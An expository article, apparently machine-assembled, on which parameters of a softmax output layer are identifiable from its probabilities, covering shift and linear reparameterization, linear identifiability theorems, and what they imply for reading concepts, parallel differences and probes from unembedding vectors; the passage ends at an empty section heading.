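# Which parameters of a softmax output layer are identifiable, and what this means for reading concepts from unembedding vectors

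## What a softmax output layer computes and what its probabilities leave open

A softmax output layer is the last stage of most neural networks that choose among a fixed list of options. An image classifier uses one to choose a label for a photograph, and a language model uses one to choose the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. The earlier layers turn the input x into a list of d numbers, the context vector h(x). The output layer holds an unembedding vector u_y, also of d numbers, for each label or token y, and computes y's score, called a logit, as the dot product h(x)·u_y. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials.

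p(y | x) = exp(h(x)·u_y) / Σ_k exp(h(x)·u_k)

The sum runs over all V labels. This formula describes many models. *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026) lists image classifiers built on the ResNet architecture and the language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT among them. Some output layers also add a constant, called a bias, to each logit. We leave biases out for now because the algebra is simpler without them.

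A small case shows the arithmetic. Let d be 2, let there be three tokens a, b and c, and let

h = (1, 2), u_a = (1, 0), u_b = (0, 1), u_c = (−1, −1).

The logits are 1 for a, 2 for b and −3 for c. Their exponentials are about 2.72, 7.39 and 0.05, which add up to 10.16, so a gets probability 0.268, b gets 0.727 and c gets 0.005.

Researchers who want to know what a language model has learned often look at its unembedding vectors. They measure the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, or check whether the step from "man" to "woman" points the same way as the step from "king" to "queen". But many different sets of vectors produce exactly the same probabilities for every input, so a measurement that differs between two such sets can't be a fact about how the model behaves.

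Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if different values of it always produce different distributions of the observable data, so that unlimited data would determine its value. Unembedding vectors are identifiable only up to a transformation, meaning that the probabilities determine them except for a stated set of changes. The remaining question is how large that set is.

### Log-odds and difference vectors

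Single probabilities are awkward to work with, because every token's vector enters every one of them through the denominator. Ratios are easier. Divide the probability of a by the probability of b and the denominators cancel. Take the logarithm and the exponentials go as well:

log [ p(a | x) / p(b | x) ] = h(x)·u_a − h(x)·u_b = h(x)·(u_a − u_b)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a against b, and u_a − u_b is their difference vector. In the example, the difference vector is (1, −1) and its dot product with h is −1. This matches the probabilities, since 0.268 / 0.727 is 0.368, which is e to the power −1. For a against c, the difference vector is (2, 1) and the log-odds are 4, so the model assigns a about 55 times the probability of c.

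The log-odds of a against b do not depend on the vector of c. *Multinomial Logit and Conditional Logit*, a manual page for the SAS statistics software, derives the same expression for regression models and likewise notes that the odds between two alternatives do not depend on any of the others.

The log-odds of the other V − 1 tokens against a fixed reference token determine all V probabilities, because the probabilities sum to 1. Two models therefore agree on every probability exactly when they agree on every log-odds. Since the log-odds of token a against token b are h(x)·(u_a − u_b), a change to a model preserves its probabilities exactly when it leaves all of these products unchanged.

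### Two changes that leave every probability alone

Adding the same vector s to every unembedding vector does not change the probabilities, because they depend on the unembedding vectors only through their differences, and (u_a + s) − (u_b + s) = u_a − u_b. This property is called shift invariance. It also follows directly from the softmax formula. Every logit changes by h(x)·s, so every exponential is multiplied by exp(h(x)·s), and this factor cancels between numerator and denominator. Nielsen writes out this second proof in full and notes that the fact is old.

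Adding s = (3, −1) to the three vectors of the example gives (4, −1), (3, 0) and (2, −2), and raises each logit by 1, to 2, 3 and −2. In the context h = (2, −1), the same shift raises every logit by 7. The probabilities stay the same in both contexts because they depend only on the differences between logits within a context.

The other change acts on both sides of the dot product at once. Take any invertible d × d matrix A, replace every u_y by A u_y, and replace every h(x) by A⁻ᵀh(x), where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. Then

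(A⁻ᵀh(x))·(A u_y) = h(x)ᵀ A⁻¹ A u_y = h(x)·u_y

and even the logits stay where they were. This is linear reparameterization. Any network that can compute h(x) can compute A⁻ᵀh(x) with one more matrix multiplication, so the altered vectors belong to a perfectly good model.

Applying A = diag(2, 0.5) to the shifted example doubles the first coordinate of every unembedding vector and halves the second. The context vector changes in the opposite way, from (1, 2) to (0.5, 4).

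| | Original | After the shift | After the shift and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (0.5, 4) |
| u_a | (1, 0) | (4, −1) | (8, −0.5) |
| u_b | (0, 1) | (3, 0) | (6, 0) |
| u_c | (−1, −1) | (2, −2) | (4, −1) |
| Logits of a, b, c | 1, 2, −3 | 2, 3, −2 | 2, 3, −2 |
| Probabilities of a, b, c | 0.268, 0.727, 0.005 | 0.268, 0.727, 0.005 | 0.268, 0.727, 0.005 |
| u_a − u_b | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (2, −0.5) |
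| u_a − u_c | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (4, 0.5) |
| Cosine between these two differences | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.93 |

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, put the two changes into one formula. In the notation used here, u_y becomes A u_y + s while h(x) becomes A⁻ᵀh(x). (In the table the shift comes before the matrix, which amounts to the same thing with s = (6, −0.5).)

Overall rescaling is the special case in which A multiplies the unembedding vectors by a single number t and A⁻ᵀ divides the context vectors by t. In another special case, A is a rotation, so A⁻ᵀ equals A and the context and unembedding vectors rotate together.

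Some similar-looking changes do alter the probabilities. Doubling the unembedding vectors without halving the context vectors doubles every log-odds, which in the example would raise the probability of b from 0.727 to 0.88. Adding a fixed vector to every context vector can also change the probabilities, although adding one to every unembedding vector does not. If (1, 0) is added to h, the logits become 2, 2 and −4, making a and b equally likely.

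If the layer has a bias for each token, the biases can absorb a translation of the context vectors. In the tied example, biases of −1, 0 and 1 bring the logits back to 1, 2 and −3. Lee and Kondor handle this by appending a constant 1 to the context vector and the bias to the unembedding vector. In the original coordinates, h(x) can then undergo an affine transformation, which is a matrix multiplication followed by a translation, rather than only a matrix multiplication.

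### Known inputs and learned context vectors

How much of this freedom exists in practice depends on whether anybody can touch h(x).

In multinomial logistic regression, the statistical model that the output layer is based on, we cannot apply A to h(x), because h(x) is recorded data. In Rodríguez's example in *The Multinomial Logit Model*, the input is a woman's age and the outcomes are sterilization, another method of contraception, or none, so applying A would mean changing the recorded ages. Only the unembedding vectors (here, the regression coefficients) can vary. If the inputs span the d-dimensional space, meaning that every vector in it is a linear combination of them, the only freedom left is the shift, which adds the same vector to every unembedding vector.

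Suppose two sets of coefficients, u and u′, give the same probabilities for every input. Then h(x)·[(u′_a − u′_b) − (u_a − u_b)] = 0 for every x and every pair of labels a and b. Since the vectors h(x) span the space, the bracketed vector must be zero, so u′_a − u_a = u′_b − u_b for every pair. The two sets therefore differ only by a shift, which adds the same vector to every label's coefficients.

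The spanning condition is needed here. If every input in the example were a multiple of (1, 2), adding (2, −1) to u_a alone would not change the probabilities for any input.

The vectors for V labels in d dimensions contain V·d numbers. The shift leaves d of them undetermined, so the probabilities determine (V − 1)d. The documentation for McFadden's choice model in Stata, another statistics package, gives the same count. With A alternatives and m variables describing the person who chooses, Stata estimates m(A − 1) coefficients for those variables, plus A − 1 intercepts, because only differences among the utilities matter.

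A neural network is a different case, because it learns h(x) together with the unembedding vectors. No record exists of what the context vectors ought to be, so A is free as well. An invertible matrix has d² free entries, and the count falls to

(V − 1)d − d² = d(V − 1 − d).

This holds in the generic case without biases, where the context vectors and the difference vectors each span the space. With biases, the same counting gives (V − 1)(d + 1) numbers for known inputs and (V − 1 − d)(d + 1) for learned ones. Showing that the shift and A are the only sources of freedom requires a separate proof. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) restates the theorem, which comes from Roeder and colleagues (2021).

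For the three-token example, the count is 2 × (3 − 1 − 2) = 0. With learned context vectors, the probabilities determine none of the six numbers in the token vectors, whereas with known inputs they would determine four. We can shift c to the origin and choose A so that the difference vectors u_a − u_c = (2, 1) and u_b − u_c = (1, 2) become (1, 0) and (0, 1). The context vector then becomes (4, 5), whose entries are the log-odds of a and b against c. Any three tokens whose vectors do not lie on one line can be moved to these same positions, so the positions hold no information, and the context vectors alone determine the probabilities.

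Adding a fourth token f, with u_f = (1, 1) in the original coordinates, changes that. Then u_f − u_c = (2, 2), which is two thirds of (2, 1) plus two thirds of (1, 2), so f has standard coordinates (2/3, 2/3). No shift or choice of A can change these two fractions, because they describe the layer's behaviour. In every context, the log-odds of f against c equal two thirds of the sum of the log-odds of a and of b against c. Here that sum is 9, so the log-odds of f against c are 6, which matches the difference between the original logits of f and c, 3 and −3. In general, d + 1 tokens fix the coordinates, and each of the remaining V − 1 − d tokens contributes d such numbers.

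The shift and A affect every length and angle in the layer, even though they account for a small share of its degrees of freedom at realistic sizes. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens in 1,000 dimensions has 50 million unembedding entries. The shift leaves 1,000 degrees of freedom undetermined and A leaves a million, so about 98% of the total are determined.

The count d(V − 1 − d) applies only when the difference vectors span all d dimensions. A classifier with ten labels and 500 dimensions has only nine independent difference vectors, so the count is negative and meaningless. Its context vector can change in any direction orthogonal to every difference vector without affecting the probabilities.

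### How statisticians and economists deal with the shift

The ambiguity long predates language models. *A Multinomial Extension of the Linear Logit Model* (Theil, 1969) and *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972) are original texts on the multinomial logit, which is the softmax with known inputs. Economists use it to model how people choose among alternatives such as occupations or ways of travelling to work, and they interpret the logit as the average utility of an alternative.

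The shift is easy to see in the usual derivation, which McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) surveys. A person's utility for each alternative is a mean value plus a random term, and the person picks the alternative with the highest total. They prefer alternative i to k when i's mean utility exceeds k's by more than k's random term exceeds i's. Only the difference between mean utilities appears in this condition, so raising all the utilities by the same amount changes nobody's choice. TFResource's *Utility-based Choice Theory* likewise states that utility has no absolute zero point, so only differences between alternatives matter.

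This account yields the softmax if the random terms are independent and each has the distribution function exp(−e^(−y)), which McFadden calls Weibull and most people now call Gumbel. His survey also describes a second derivation, based on the work of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. In 1959 Luce took as an axiom that the relative odds of two alternatives stay the same when further alternatives become available. He showed that each choice probability must then be a positive number belonging to the alternative, divided by the sum of those numbers over the available alternatives.

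Debreu objected to that axiom in 1960, and the survey illustrates the problem with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. If people are indifferent between the pony and either bicycle, half of them should still choose the pony when both bicycles are available, but Luce's formula predicts that a third will. This is a serious defect in a model of shoppers whose options change. It matters less for a language model, because its list of tokens stays the same across contexts.

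Shifted versions of the coefficients fit the data equally well, so reporting a single set requires a convention. The oldest convention sets the vector of one class, the baseline, to zero. Rodríguez typically takes the last category as the baseline and models the log-odds of the others against it; SAS sets the coefficients of alternative 0 to zero. With c as the baseline, the example becomes u_a = (2, 1), u_b = (1, 2), u_c = (0, 0), with logits 4, 5 and 0. The coefficients are then easy to read because each one describes log-odds against c, but they all change if the baseline changes.

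A convention that treats all labels alike requires the vectors to sum to zero. Subtracting the mean over all labels from each vector gives the centred unembedding vectors. In the example, the original vectors already sum to zero and the shifted ones have mean (3, −1), so subtracting the mean from the shifted vectors restores the originals. Current theory still uses this convention. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026), for instance, assumes that the weights of its softmax model are centred, because a common shift has no effect.

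The remaining remedy is to select one version of the coefficients during fitting. In *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010) follow Zhu and Hastie (2004) in giving every class its own coefficients, with no baseline. They acknowledge that this form is "not estimable without constraints", but they also add a penalty on the size of the coefficients. A shift changes this penalty without changing the probabilities, so the fit selects the shifted version with the smallest penalty.

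The penalty determines which of the equivalent parameter settings is chosen. For each coordinate separately, the best shift is the number t that minimizes the penalty after t is subtracted from every class's value. If the penalty adds up squares (ridge regression), the best t is the mean across classes, so the shifted values automatically satisfy the sum-to-zero convention. If it adds up absolute values (the lasso), the best t is a median. Friedman and colleagues prove that for mixtures of the two penalties, the best t lies between the mean and the median. With coordinates 0, 0 and 6 in three classes, ridge would shift them to −2, −2 and 4, and the lasso would leave them unchanged. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so the zeros reflect the choice of penalty.

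### Why the angles between differences are still arbitrary

Centring the unembedding vectors, or working only with their differences, removes the ambiguity from the shift. This is enough when the inputs are known, but when the network learns its context vectors, the ambiguity from A remains.

The bottom row of the table gives the cosine between u_a − u_b and u_a − u_c (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions). The shift changes neither vector, so the cosine stays at 0.32. Under A it rises to 0.93, and the angle shrinks from about 72 degrees to about 21, although the model gives the same probabilities as before. Someone who saw only the transformed version might conclude that the contrast between a and b is nearly the same as the contrast between a and c. With A = diag(0.5, 2) instead, the cosine would be −0.76, and they might just as naturally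 conclude the opposite.

Given any two vectors that do not lie on one line, an invertible matrix can map them to any other two such vectors. The cosine between two such difference vectors can therefore have any value strictly between −1 and 1. To change the cosine, the matrix must stretch some directions more than others, since rotations and overall rescaling preserve cosines. For single unembedding vectors, even a shift alone can change the cosines between them.

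Every A preserves the properties that can be expressed without lengths and angles. Two parallel difference vectors stay parallel, and the ratio of their lengths stays the same. A token halfway between two others stays halfway. The dot product of a difference vector with a context vector also stays the same, provided that both come from the same version of the model, because that product is the log-odds.

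A penalty can settle the shift, but a penalty on the unembedding vectors alone cannot settle A, since one can shrink those vectors as far as one likes and let the context vectors grow to compensate. A squared penalty on the unembedding and context vectors together determines A up to a rotation or reflection, and so determines the angles. But the angles then depend on the mix of contexts in the penalty, so two models with the same probabilities in every context could have different angles. Zhou and Klindt get further with stronger assumptions. They prove that non-negative activations and a preference for small ones make each neuron track a single hidden variable behind the data, provided that these variables are non-negative and follow exponential distributions within each class, that the network has exactly as many neurons as there are variables, and that a few further conditions hold. All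 of the extra precision comes from assumptions about the data and the training, not from the output probabilities.

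## Two networks with identical output probabilities

Applying a shift and an invertible matrix A to a network gives a second network with the same probabilities. Suppose instead that two teams train networks separately, and the networks' output probabilities happen to match for every label and every input. The layers below the output may have nothing in common. Could the two sets of vectors differ in a way that a shift and an invertible matrix can't explain?

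Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that they could not, provided that the vectors are varied enough. This proviso is the diversity condition, and it has two halves: a network's context vectors must span all d dimensions, and so must its difference vectors. The theorem then runs as follows. If two networks with d-dimensional vectors give the same probabilities for every input, and one of them satisfies the diversity condition, there are an invertible matrix A and a vector s such that

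h′(x) = A⁻ᵀh(x) and u′_y = A u_y + s

for every input x and every label y, where the primes mark the second network.

Roeder and colleagues assumed that both networks satisfy the diversity condition. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, showed that only one needs to. The proof below follows their version. It does not depend on how a network computes h(x), so it covers BERT, GPT-2, GPT-3 and several image models. Roeder and colleagues exclude word2vec, the word-vector model known for the "king" and "queen" example, because it applies a further nonlinearity to its scores.

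### The proof

Choose one label c as a pivot and write v_y = u_y − u_c for the difference vector of y against it. Equal probabilities mean equal log-odds, so for every x and y

h(x)·v_y = h′(x)·v′_y.

The first network's difference vectors span the space, so d of them are linearly independent. Put those d side by side as the columns of a matrix G, and put the second network's difference vectors for the same labels into G′. The d equations for these labels become one:

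Gᵀh(x) = G′ᵀh′(x)

G has an inverse because its columns are linearly independent. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of Gᵀ gives h(x) = Aᵀh′(x), with A = G′G⁻¹. A depends only on the label vectors, so it is the same for every input x.

We still need to show that A is invertible. By the other half of the diversity condition, there are d inputs whose context vectors in the first network are linearly independent. Let H be the matrix with these vectors as columns, and let H′ be the matrix of the second network's context vectors for the same inputs. Then H = AᵀH′. A product cannot have a higher rank than either of its factors, and H has rank d, so A also has rank d and is invertible. Hence h′(x) = A⁻ᵀh(x).

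Putting this into the equation for the log-odds gives

h(x)·v_y = (A⁻ᵀh(x))·v′_y = h(x)·(A⁻¹v′_y),

so v_y − A⁻¹v′_y is orthogonal to every context vector. As in the case of known inputs, it must then be zero, because the context vectors span the space. Therefore v′_y = A v_y, and writing out the differences gives u′_y = A u_y + s with s = u′_c − A u_c.

In the three-token example from the previous section, the difference vectors of a and b against c were (2, 1) and (1, 2) in the original network, and (4, 0.5) and (2, 1) after applying the shift and the matrix. Computing G′G⁻¹ from these four vectors gives diag(2, 0.5), the matrix that produced the second version. Someone who found the two versions in unlabelled files could recover the matrix the same way.

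In the original paper, Roeder and colleagues mistakenly state the result for the unembedding vectors, as u′_y = B u_y, with no shift. The shift by (3, −1) is a counterexample. It took (1, 0) to (4, −1) and (0, 1) to (3, 0), and any matrix that does both takes u_c = (−1, −1) to (−7, 1), whereas the shifted vector is (2, −2). The result is correct for difference vectors, which is how Marconato and colleagues state it.

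### Too few labels

As with the ten-label classifier in the previous section, k labels give at most k − 1 independent difference vectors, so the diversity condition needs at least d + 1 labels. With three labels and five-dimensional context vectors, at least three dimensions stay unconstrained.

We can choose coordinates so that the two difference vectors lie along the first two axes. The three classes' unembedding vectors then have the same third, fourth and fifth coordinates, so those coordinates of h(x) can take any values without changing the probabilities. A second network could set them to zero, to the image's brightness, or to the output of some nonlinear function. In general, no 5 × 5 matrix would turn one network's context vectors into the other's. The theorem still applies to the first two coordinates, with a 2 × 2 matrix.

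The same gap exists in any classifier with no more classes than feature dimensions. Language models usually have far more tokens than dimensions, but having enough tokens does not guarantee that their difference vectors are independent. Roeder and colleagues call independence a mild assumption, arguing that randomly initialized vectors are dependent with probability zero. This argument rules out only exact dependence. Nearly dependent vectors also satisfy the condition, but they cause problems when the probabilities agree only approximately.

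The *difference* vectors must also span the space. Marconato and colleagues give a two-dimensional example with three tokens at (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). These vectors span the plane, but their differences all lie along the vertical axis. The first coordinate of h(x) therefore has no effect on the probabilities, and a second network can add a small cosine wave to it. This bends a straight row of context vectors into a wavy one, which no matrix can do. The example would fail if the two networks had to agree on their logits, because the logits of these three tokens determine both coordinates of h(x). Lee and Kondor first state their version of the theorem for networks with equal logits, where the unembedding vectors themselves only need to span the space.

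### The parts of both spaces that reach the dot product

Marconato and colleagues ask what the probabilities determine without the diversity condition. Let C be the span of the context vectors and D the span of the difference vectors. Either space may have fewer than d dimensions, and the two may lie at an angle to each other.

A log-odds is the dot product of a vector in C with a vector in D. Any part of a context vector that is orthogonal to all of D contributes nothing to it, and neither does any part of a difference vector that is orthogonal to all of C. Two subspaces remain:

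- M, which consists of the orthogonal projections onto C of the vectors in D
- N, which consists of the orthogonal projections onto D of the vectors in C

With P_M and P_N for the projections onto them,

h(x)·v_y = (P_M h(x))·(P_N v_y).

M and N always have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity. It equals the dimension of C minus the dimension of the subspace of C orthogonal to every difference vector.

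Suppose d is 3, the context vectors fill the plane of the first and second axes, and the difference vectors fill the plane of the first and third. Each set spans two dimensions, but the dot product of a context vector and a difference vector is the product of their first coordinates, so the effective complexity is 1. M and N are the same line here, but they can differ. If d is 2, all context vectors are multiples of (1, 0), and all difference vectors are multiples of (1, 1), then M is the horizontal axis and N is the diagonal.

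The effective complexity can also be computed as the rank of a table of log-odds, with a row for each input and a column for each label against the pivot. The rank is the smallest number of columns from which the others follow as linear combinations. The probabilities determine the log-odds, so two networks with the same probabilities have the same effective complexity, however many dimensions each uses.

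This leads to their theorem for networks of different dimensions. Two networks give the same probabilities exactly when they have the same effective complexity and two linear maps connect their effective parts:

P_M h(x) = S P_M′ h′(x) and P_N v_y = T P_N′ v′_y

S maps M′ invertibly onto M, T maps N′ invertibly onto N, and SᵀT = P_M′ P_N′, so the dot products agree. When both networks have the same d and the diversity condition holds, M and N are the whole space and the result reduces to the earlier theorem. The proof follows the same steps as the earlier one, using pseudo-inverses where a matrix may not be invertible.

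A three-dimensional copy of the running example illustrates the extra freedom. In the copy, every token vector has a third coordinate of 0, and the third coordinate of h(x) is the length of the text in characters. The copy produces the same probabilities as the two-dimensional original and has the same effective complexity, 2. The text length can be read from the context vector, but it has no effect on the next token.

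Marconato and colleagues note that two separately trained language models would meet the theorem's premise if both had enough capacity to reproduce the true distribution of text and training found the best fit. They give two reasons to doubt that models have this capacity. First, a fixed d limits which distributions a model can express, and perhaps no finite d is large enough. Second, a softmax gives every sequence a probability above zero, but some sequences never occur in real text. The two models would also need the same vocabulary.

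### Parallel differences and proportional log-odds

The step from "easy" to "easiest" often runs roughly parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest", and researchers take this as a sign that the model has a direction for superlatives. Marconato and colleagues state exactly what such parallelism implies about a model's behaviour. Write

δ = u_easiest − u_easy and ε = u_luckiest − u_lucky.

Their lemma is that δ and ε are parallel within N, meaning that P_N δ = β P_N ε for some number β other than zero, exactly when

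log [ p(easiest | x) / p(easy | x) ] = β · log [ p(luckiest | x) / p(lucky | x) ]

in every context x.

To prove this, let w = δ − βε. The two log-odds are h(x)·δ and h(x)·ε, so the second equation holds in every context exactly when h(x)·w = 0 for every x. Since w lies in D, h(x)·w = (P_D h(x))·w, where P_D is the projection onto D. The vectors P_D h(x) span N by definition, so h(x)·w = 0 for every x exactly when w is orthogonal to N. This is equivalent to P_N w = 0, or P_N δ = β P_N ε.

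The running example has the tokens a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and f = (1, 1). Adding a token e at (3, −1) gives u_e − u_f = (2, −2), which is twice u_a − u_b. In the context (1, 2), the log-odds of e against f are −2 and those of a against b are −1. In the context (2, −1), they are 6 and 3.

"In every context" is a strong requirement. The odds of "easiest" over "easy" must track those of "luckiest" over "lucky" after "She was the", after "Dear Sir", and in the middle of a page of computer code. If β = 1, anything that multiplies one pair's odds by ten must do the same to the other's. If the output layer has biases, the bias of "easiest" minus that of "easy" must also be β times the corresponding difference for the other pair, because a bias acts as one more coordinate of the unembedding vector.

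### Properties that every equivalent network shares

One side of the lemma involves only probabilities, so if δ and ε are parallel within N in one network, the corresponding differences are parallel within N′, with the same ratio β, in every network with the same probabilities. Otherwise, they are parallel in none of these networks. This is the simplest case of the pattern that gave *All or None* its title.

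The main case concerns questions. Take a text s, such as "All roads lead to Rome", and append a query q, such as "What is the written language?". The network computes one context vector for the text alone and another for the text with the query. It represents the query linearly if a fixed matrix B and a fixed vector b turn the one into the other,

h(s, q) = B h(s) + b,

for every text s. In other words, the context vector already contains what the network needs to answer the question, in a form that one matrix can extract before anybody asks.

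When the diversity condition holds, this property carries over to any equivalent network of the same dimension. Replacing h by Aᵀh′ on both sides gives

h′(s, q) = (A⁻ᵀBAᵀ) h′(s) + A⁻ᵀb.

The new matrix and vector are also the same for every text, so either all the equivalent networks represent the query linearly or none of them does.

Marconato and colleagues require the equation to hold only within a chosen subspace Γ, which the difference vectors of the relevant answers might span. Without diversity, the all-or-none result still holds if Γ lies inside N and the directions of h(s) from which B extracts the answer lie inside M. The result also applies to linear probes. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" against "no" after "Is the text written in English?" equal w·h(s) + b for some probe direction w. If w lies in M, every equivalent network has a matching probe. If the probe instead relies on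 a coordinate of h(s) that does not affect the next-token probabilities, like the text length above, another network may scramble that coordinate. The probe would then work on the first network but might have no counterpart on the second, even though both networks would give the same answer to the question.

Lee and Kondor look for families of probes whose success does not depend on which equivalent version of a network they are applied to. They prove that, apart from the family containing only zero, the only finite-dimensional families of continuous, single-valued probes that are unchanged by every invertible affine change of coordinates are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes with a constant term are the polynomials up to degree one, so they have this invariance, but restricting them to a few coordinates breaks it. If a linear probe can find a concept in one version of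 a diverse network, a linear probe can therefore find it in every equivalent version, but a single neuron may carry the concept in some versions and not in others.

Token differences can also be parallel in one network but not in another with the same output probabilities. Suppose that every context vector in a three-dimensional network has third coordinate 0, and that two of the token differences are (2, −2, 0) and (1, −1, 0), which are parallel. Changing the token vectors so that these differences become (2, −2, 5) and (1, −1, −3) doesn't change any probability, but the differences are no longer parallel. Their projections onto N are still parallel, as the lemma requires.

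Marconato and colleagues point out that their theorem does not explain why published plots of word and sentence vectors often show parallel steps. These plots are usually made with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions in which the vectors vary most. The theorem allows any amount of variation in directions that do not affect the probabilities, and large variation there would dominate the plot and hide the steps. Since the steps are visible, that variation must be small in the models people have plotted, but equality of probabilities does not explain why. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may simply hold in these models, or that the architecture or the training algorithm favours some of the equivalent networks over others, but they do not choose between these explanations. The all-or-none theorem also does not explain where linear properties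 come from. It shows that if one network has such a property, its equivalents have it too, but it allows for the possibility that none of them have it.

### The experiments of 2020

Roeder and colleagues tested whether separately trained networks come close to the linear relation in practice. They mainly used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of one network's coordinates that correlate most strongly with linear combinations of the other's. The mean correlation is 1 if one set of context vectors is an invertible linear image of the other, and 0 if the two sets are uncorrelated.

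They began with a simulation built to satisfy every assumption. They drew points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, divided them into 18 classes by angle, and added 20 input dimensions of pure noise. To ensure the model could fit the data exactly, they replaced the original labels with those predicted by a small network of the same architecture, with a two-dimensional bottleneck. They then trained two randomly initialized networks on this task. The networks' mean correlation reached its maximum in about 4,000 iterations.

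The next test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Given a patch from the top half of an image, the network had to pick the matching bottom patch from a set of distractors, using 64-dimensional vectors. The similarity between separately trained networks rose during training, and it also rose with the size of the dataset and the number of hidden units. The number of hidden units ranged from 64 to 8,192, with five pairs of networks compared at each size.

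The language experiment fed about 2,000 sentences to the four public sizes of GPT-2, the largest of which has about 1.5 billion parameters. It compared context vectors from the last layer and from three earlier layers, after reducing each set to its 16, 64, 256 or 768 leading principal components. Across the four models, the last-layer vectors were much more alike than the earlier-layer vectors, as one would expect if the theorem applies only to the last layer.

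This is encouraging but loose support. The four models give different probabilities and differ in dimension, so the 2020 theorem does not strictly apply to any pair of them. Reducing to principal components adds another problem, because an invertible matrix preserves canonical correlations but can change the principal components by stretching a minor direction into a major one. Two equivalent networks could therefore score badly on their 16 leading components.

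### Agreement with each other and with the world

The theorem relates one network's learned vectors to another's, not to what the inputs depict. Two networks' vectors can therefore correspond to each other without capturing the true factors behind the inputs, such as the position and size of an object in an image. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* and ask when a classifier recovers those factors.

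Their answer depends on a model of how the data arise. Every input x comes from a hidden vector z of unit length, through some function that never maps two hidden vectors to the same input. Each class c has a centre m_c, also of unit length, and the hidden vectors of the class cluster around it with density proportional to exp(κ m_c·z), where a larger κ means a tighter cluster. They prove that, under these assumptions, a network that minimizes the standard classification loss has context vectors that are a linear function of z.

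The link with the earlier theorem takes one line. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

p(c | z) = exp(κ m_c·z) / Σ_k exp(κ m_k·z).

This is a softmax output layer with context vector z and unembedding vectors κ m_c, so we can treat the data-generating process as the second network. A classifier that has learned the true probabilities agrees with it on every input. If the class centres are also numerous and spread out enough to meet the diversity condition, one matrix relates h(x) to z. The only new assumption is that the data-generating process has the same form as the classifier. The matrix is still unknown, so each coordinate of h(x) may mix several factors. The stronger assumptions in Zhou and Klindt's *Complete or Sparse* rule out this mixing.

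Reizinger and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated data with 1,000 samples and five random seeds. They measured how much of the variation in z a linear map from h(x) could explain.

| Dimensions of z | Classes | Distribution within a class | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | As assumed, κ = 10 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 100 | As assumed, κ = 10 | 97.2% |
| 20 | 100 | As assumed, κ = 10 | 82.1% |
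| 5 | 10 | As assumed, κ = 10 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 100 | As assumed, κ = 50 | 65.5% |
| 5 | 100 | Laplace (violates the assumption) | 85.4% |
| 5 | 100 | Normal (violates the assumption) | 99.6% |

The two lowest scores come from settings that satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and one setting that violates them scores almost perfectly. So with finite data and ordinary training, how well a network recovers the factors depends on a lot besides whether the assumptions hold.

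The theorem is a less convincing explanation for the results on images. A convolutional network was trained only to name the shape in dSprites, a set of simple drawings. A linear map from its 512-dimensional context vectors predicted the shape's horizontal position with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.92 from the raw pixels. On Shapes 3D, the correlation for object size was 0.99, compared with 0.21 from the pixels. But dSprites has just three shapes, so the probabilities constrain only two of the 512 dimensions. Another network could give every image the same shape probabilities without encoding position in its context vectors. The architecture and training must therefore be why this network's context vectors encode position.

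The same difficulty arises with ImageNet photographs, which annotators had marked for properties such as unusual brightness or texture. Linear classifiers predicted most of these properties better than chance from the features of two pretrained networks, a vision transformer and a ResNet-50. The vision transformer has 768 features, few enough for ImageNet's 1,000 labels to satisfy the diversity condition. The ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so the labels leave at least 1,049 dimensions unconstrained. The ResNet-50 did slightly better, and Reizinger and colleagues suggest this may be because it has more features.

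## Two networks with nearly identical output probabilities

Separately trained networks never give exactly the same probabilities, so the theorem of the previous section never applies to them. An approximate version would guarantee that networks with nearly equal probabilities have nearly linearly related vectors. Whether such a theorem exists depends on how we measure the difference between the probabilities.

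### What the Kullback–Leibler divergence misses

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single input x, the divergence between one network's probabilities p and another's p′ is

KL = Σ_y p(y | x) · log [ p(y | x) / p′(y | x) ]

and we then average it over the inputs. It is never negative, it is zero only when the two networks agree on everything, and its value can change if p and p′ swap places. It is also closely tied to training. If the labels come from p, the average classification loss of p′ exceeds that of p by exactly the divergence.

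KL divergence weights each log-ratio by the label's probability under the first model, so rare tokens contribute little. Suppose the first model gives a rare token probability 10⁻⁶, the second gives it 10⁻⁹, and a single common token gets the rest. The rare token adds 10⁻⁶ × log 1000 to the divergence, and the change in the common token's probability subtracts about 10⁻⁶, leaving 5.9 × 10⁻⁶. On text sampled from the first model, it would take about 170,000 tokens, on average, for the second model's total loss to exceed the first's by 1. Yet the log-odds of the rare token against the common one differ by log 1000, about 6.9, and the models' vectors must differ enough to produce that gap.

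Most tokens are rare in most contexts, so the divergence depends very little on most of a language model's log-odds. But a small divergence does constrain the log-odds between plausible tokens. By Pinsker's inequality, no token's probability can differ between the models by more than the square root of half the divergence. If the divergence in some context is 0.0001, that limit is about 0.007, so the log-odds between two tokens that each have probability 0.2 in one model differ by less than 0.08 between the models.

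### Small divergence without a linear relation

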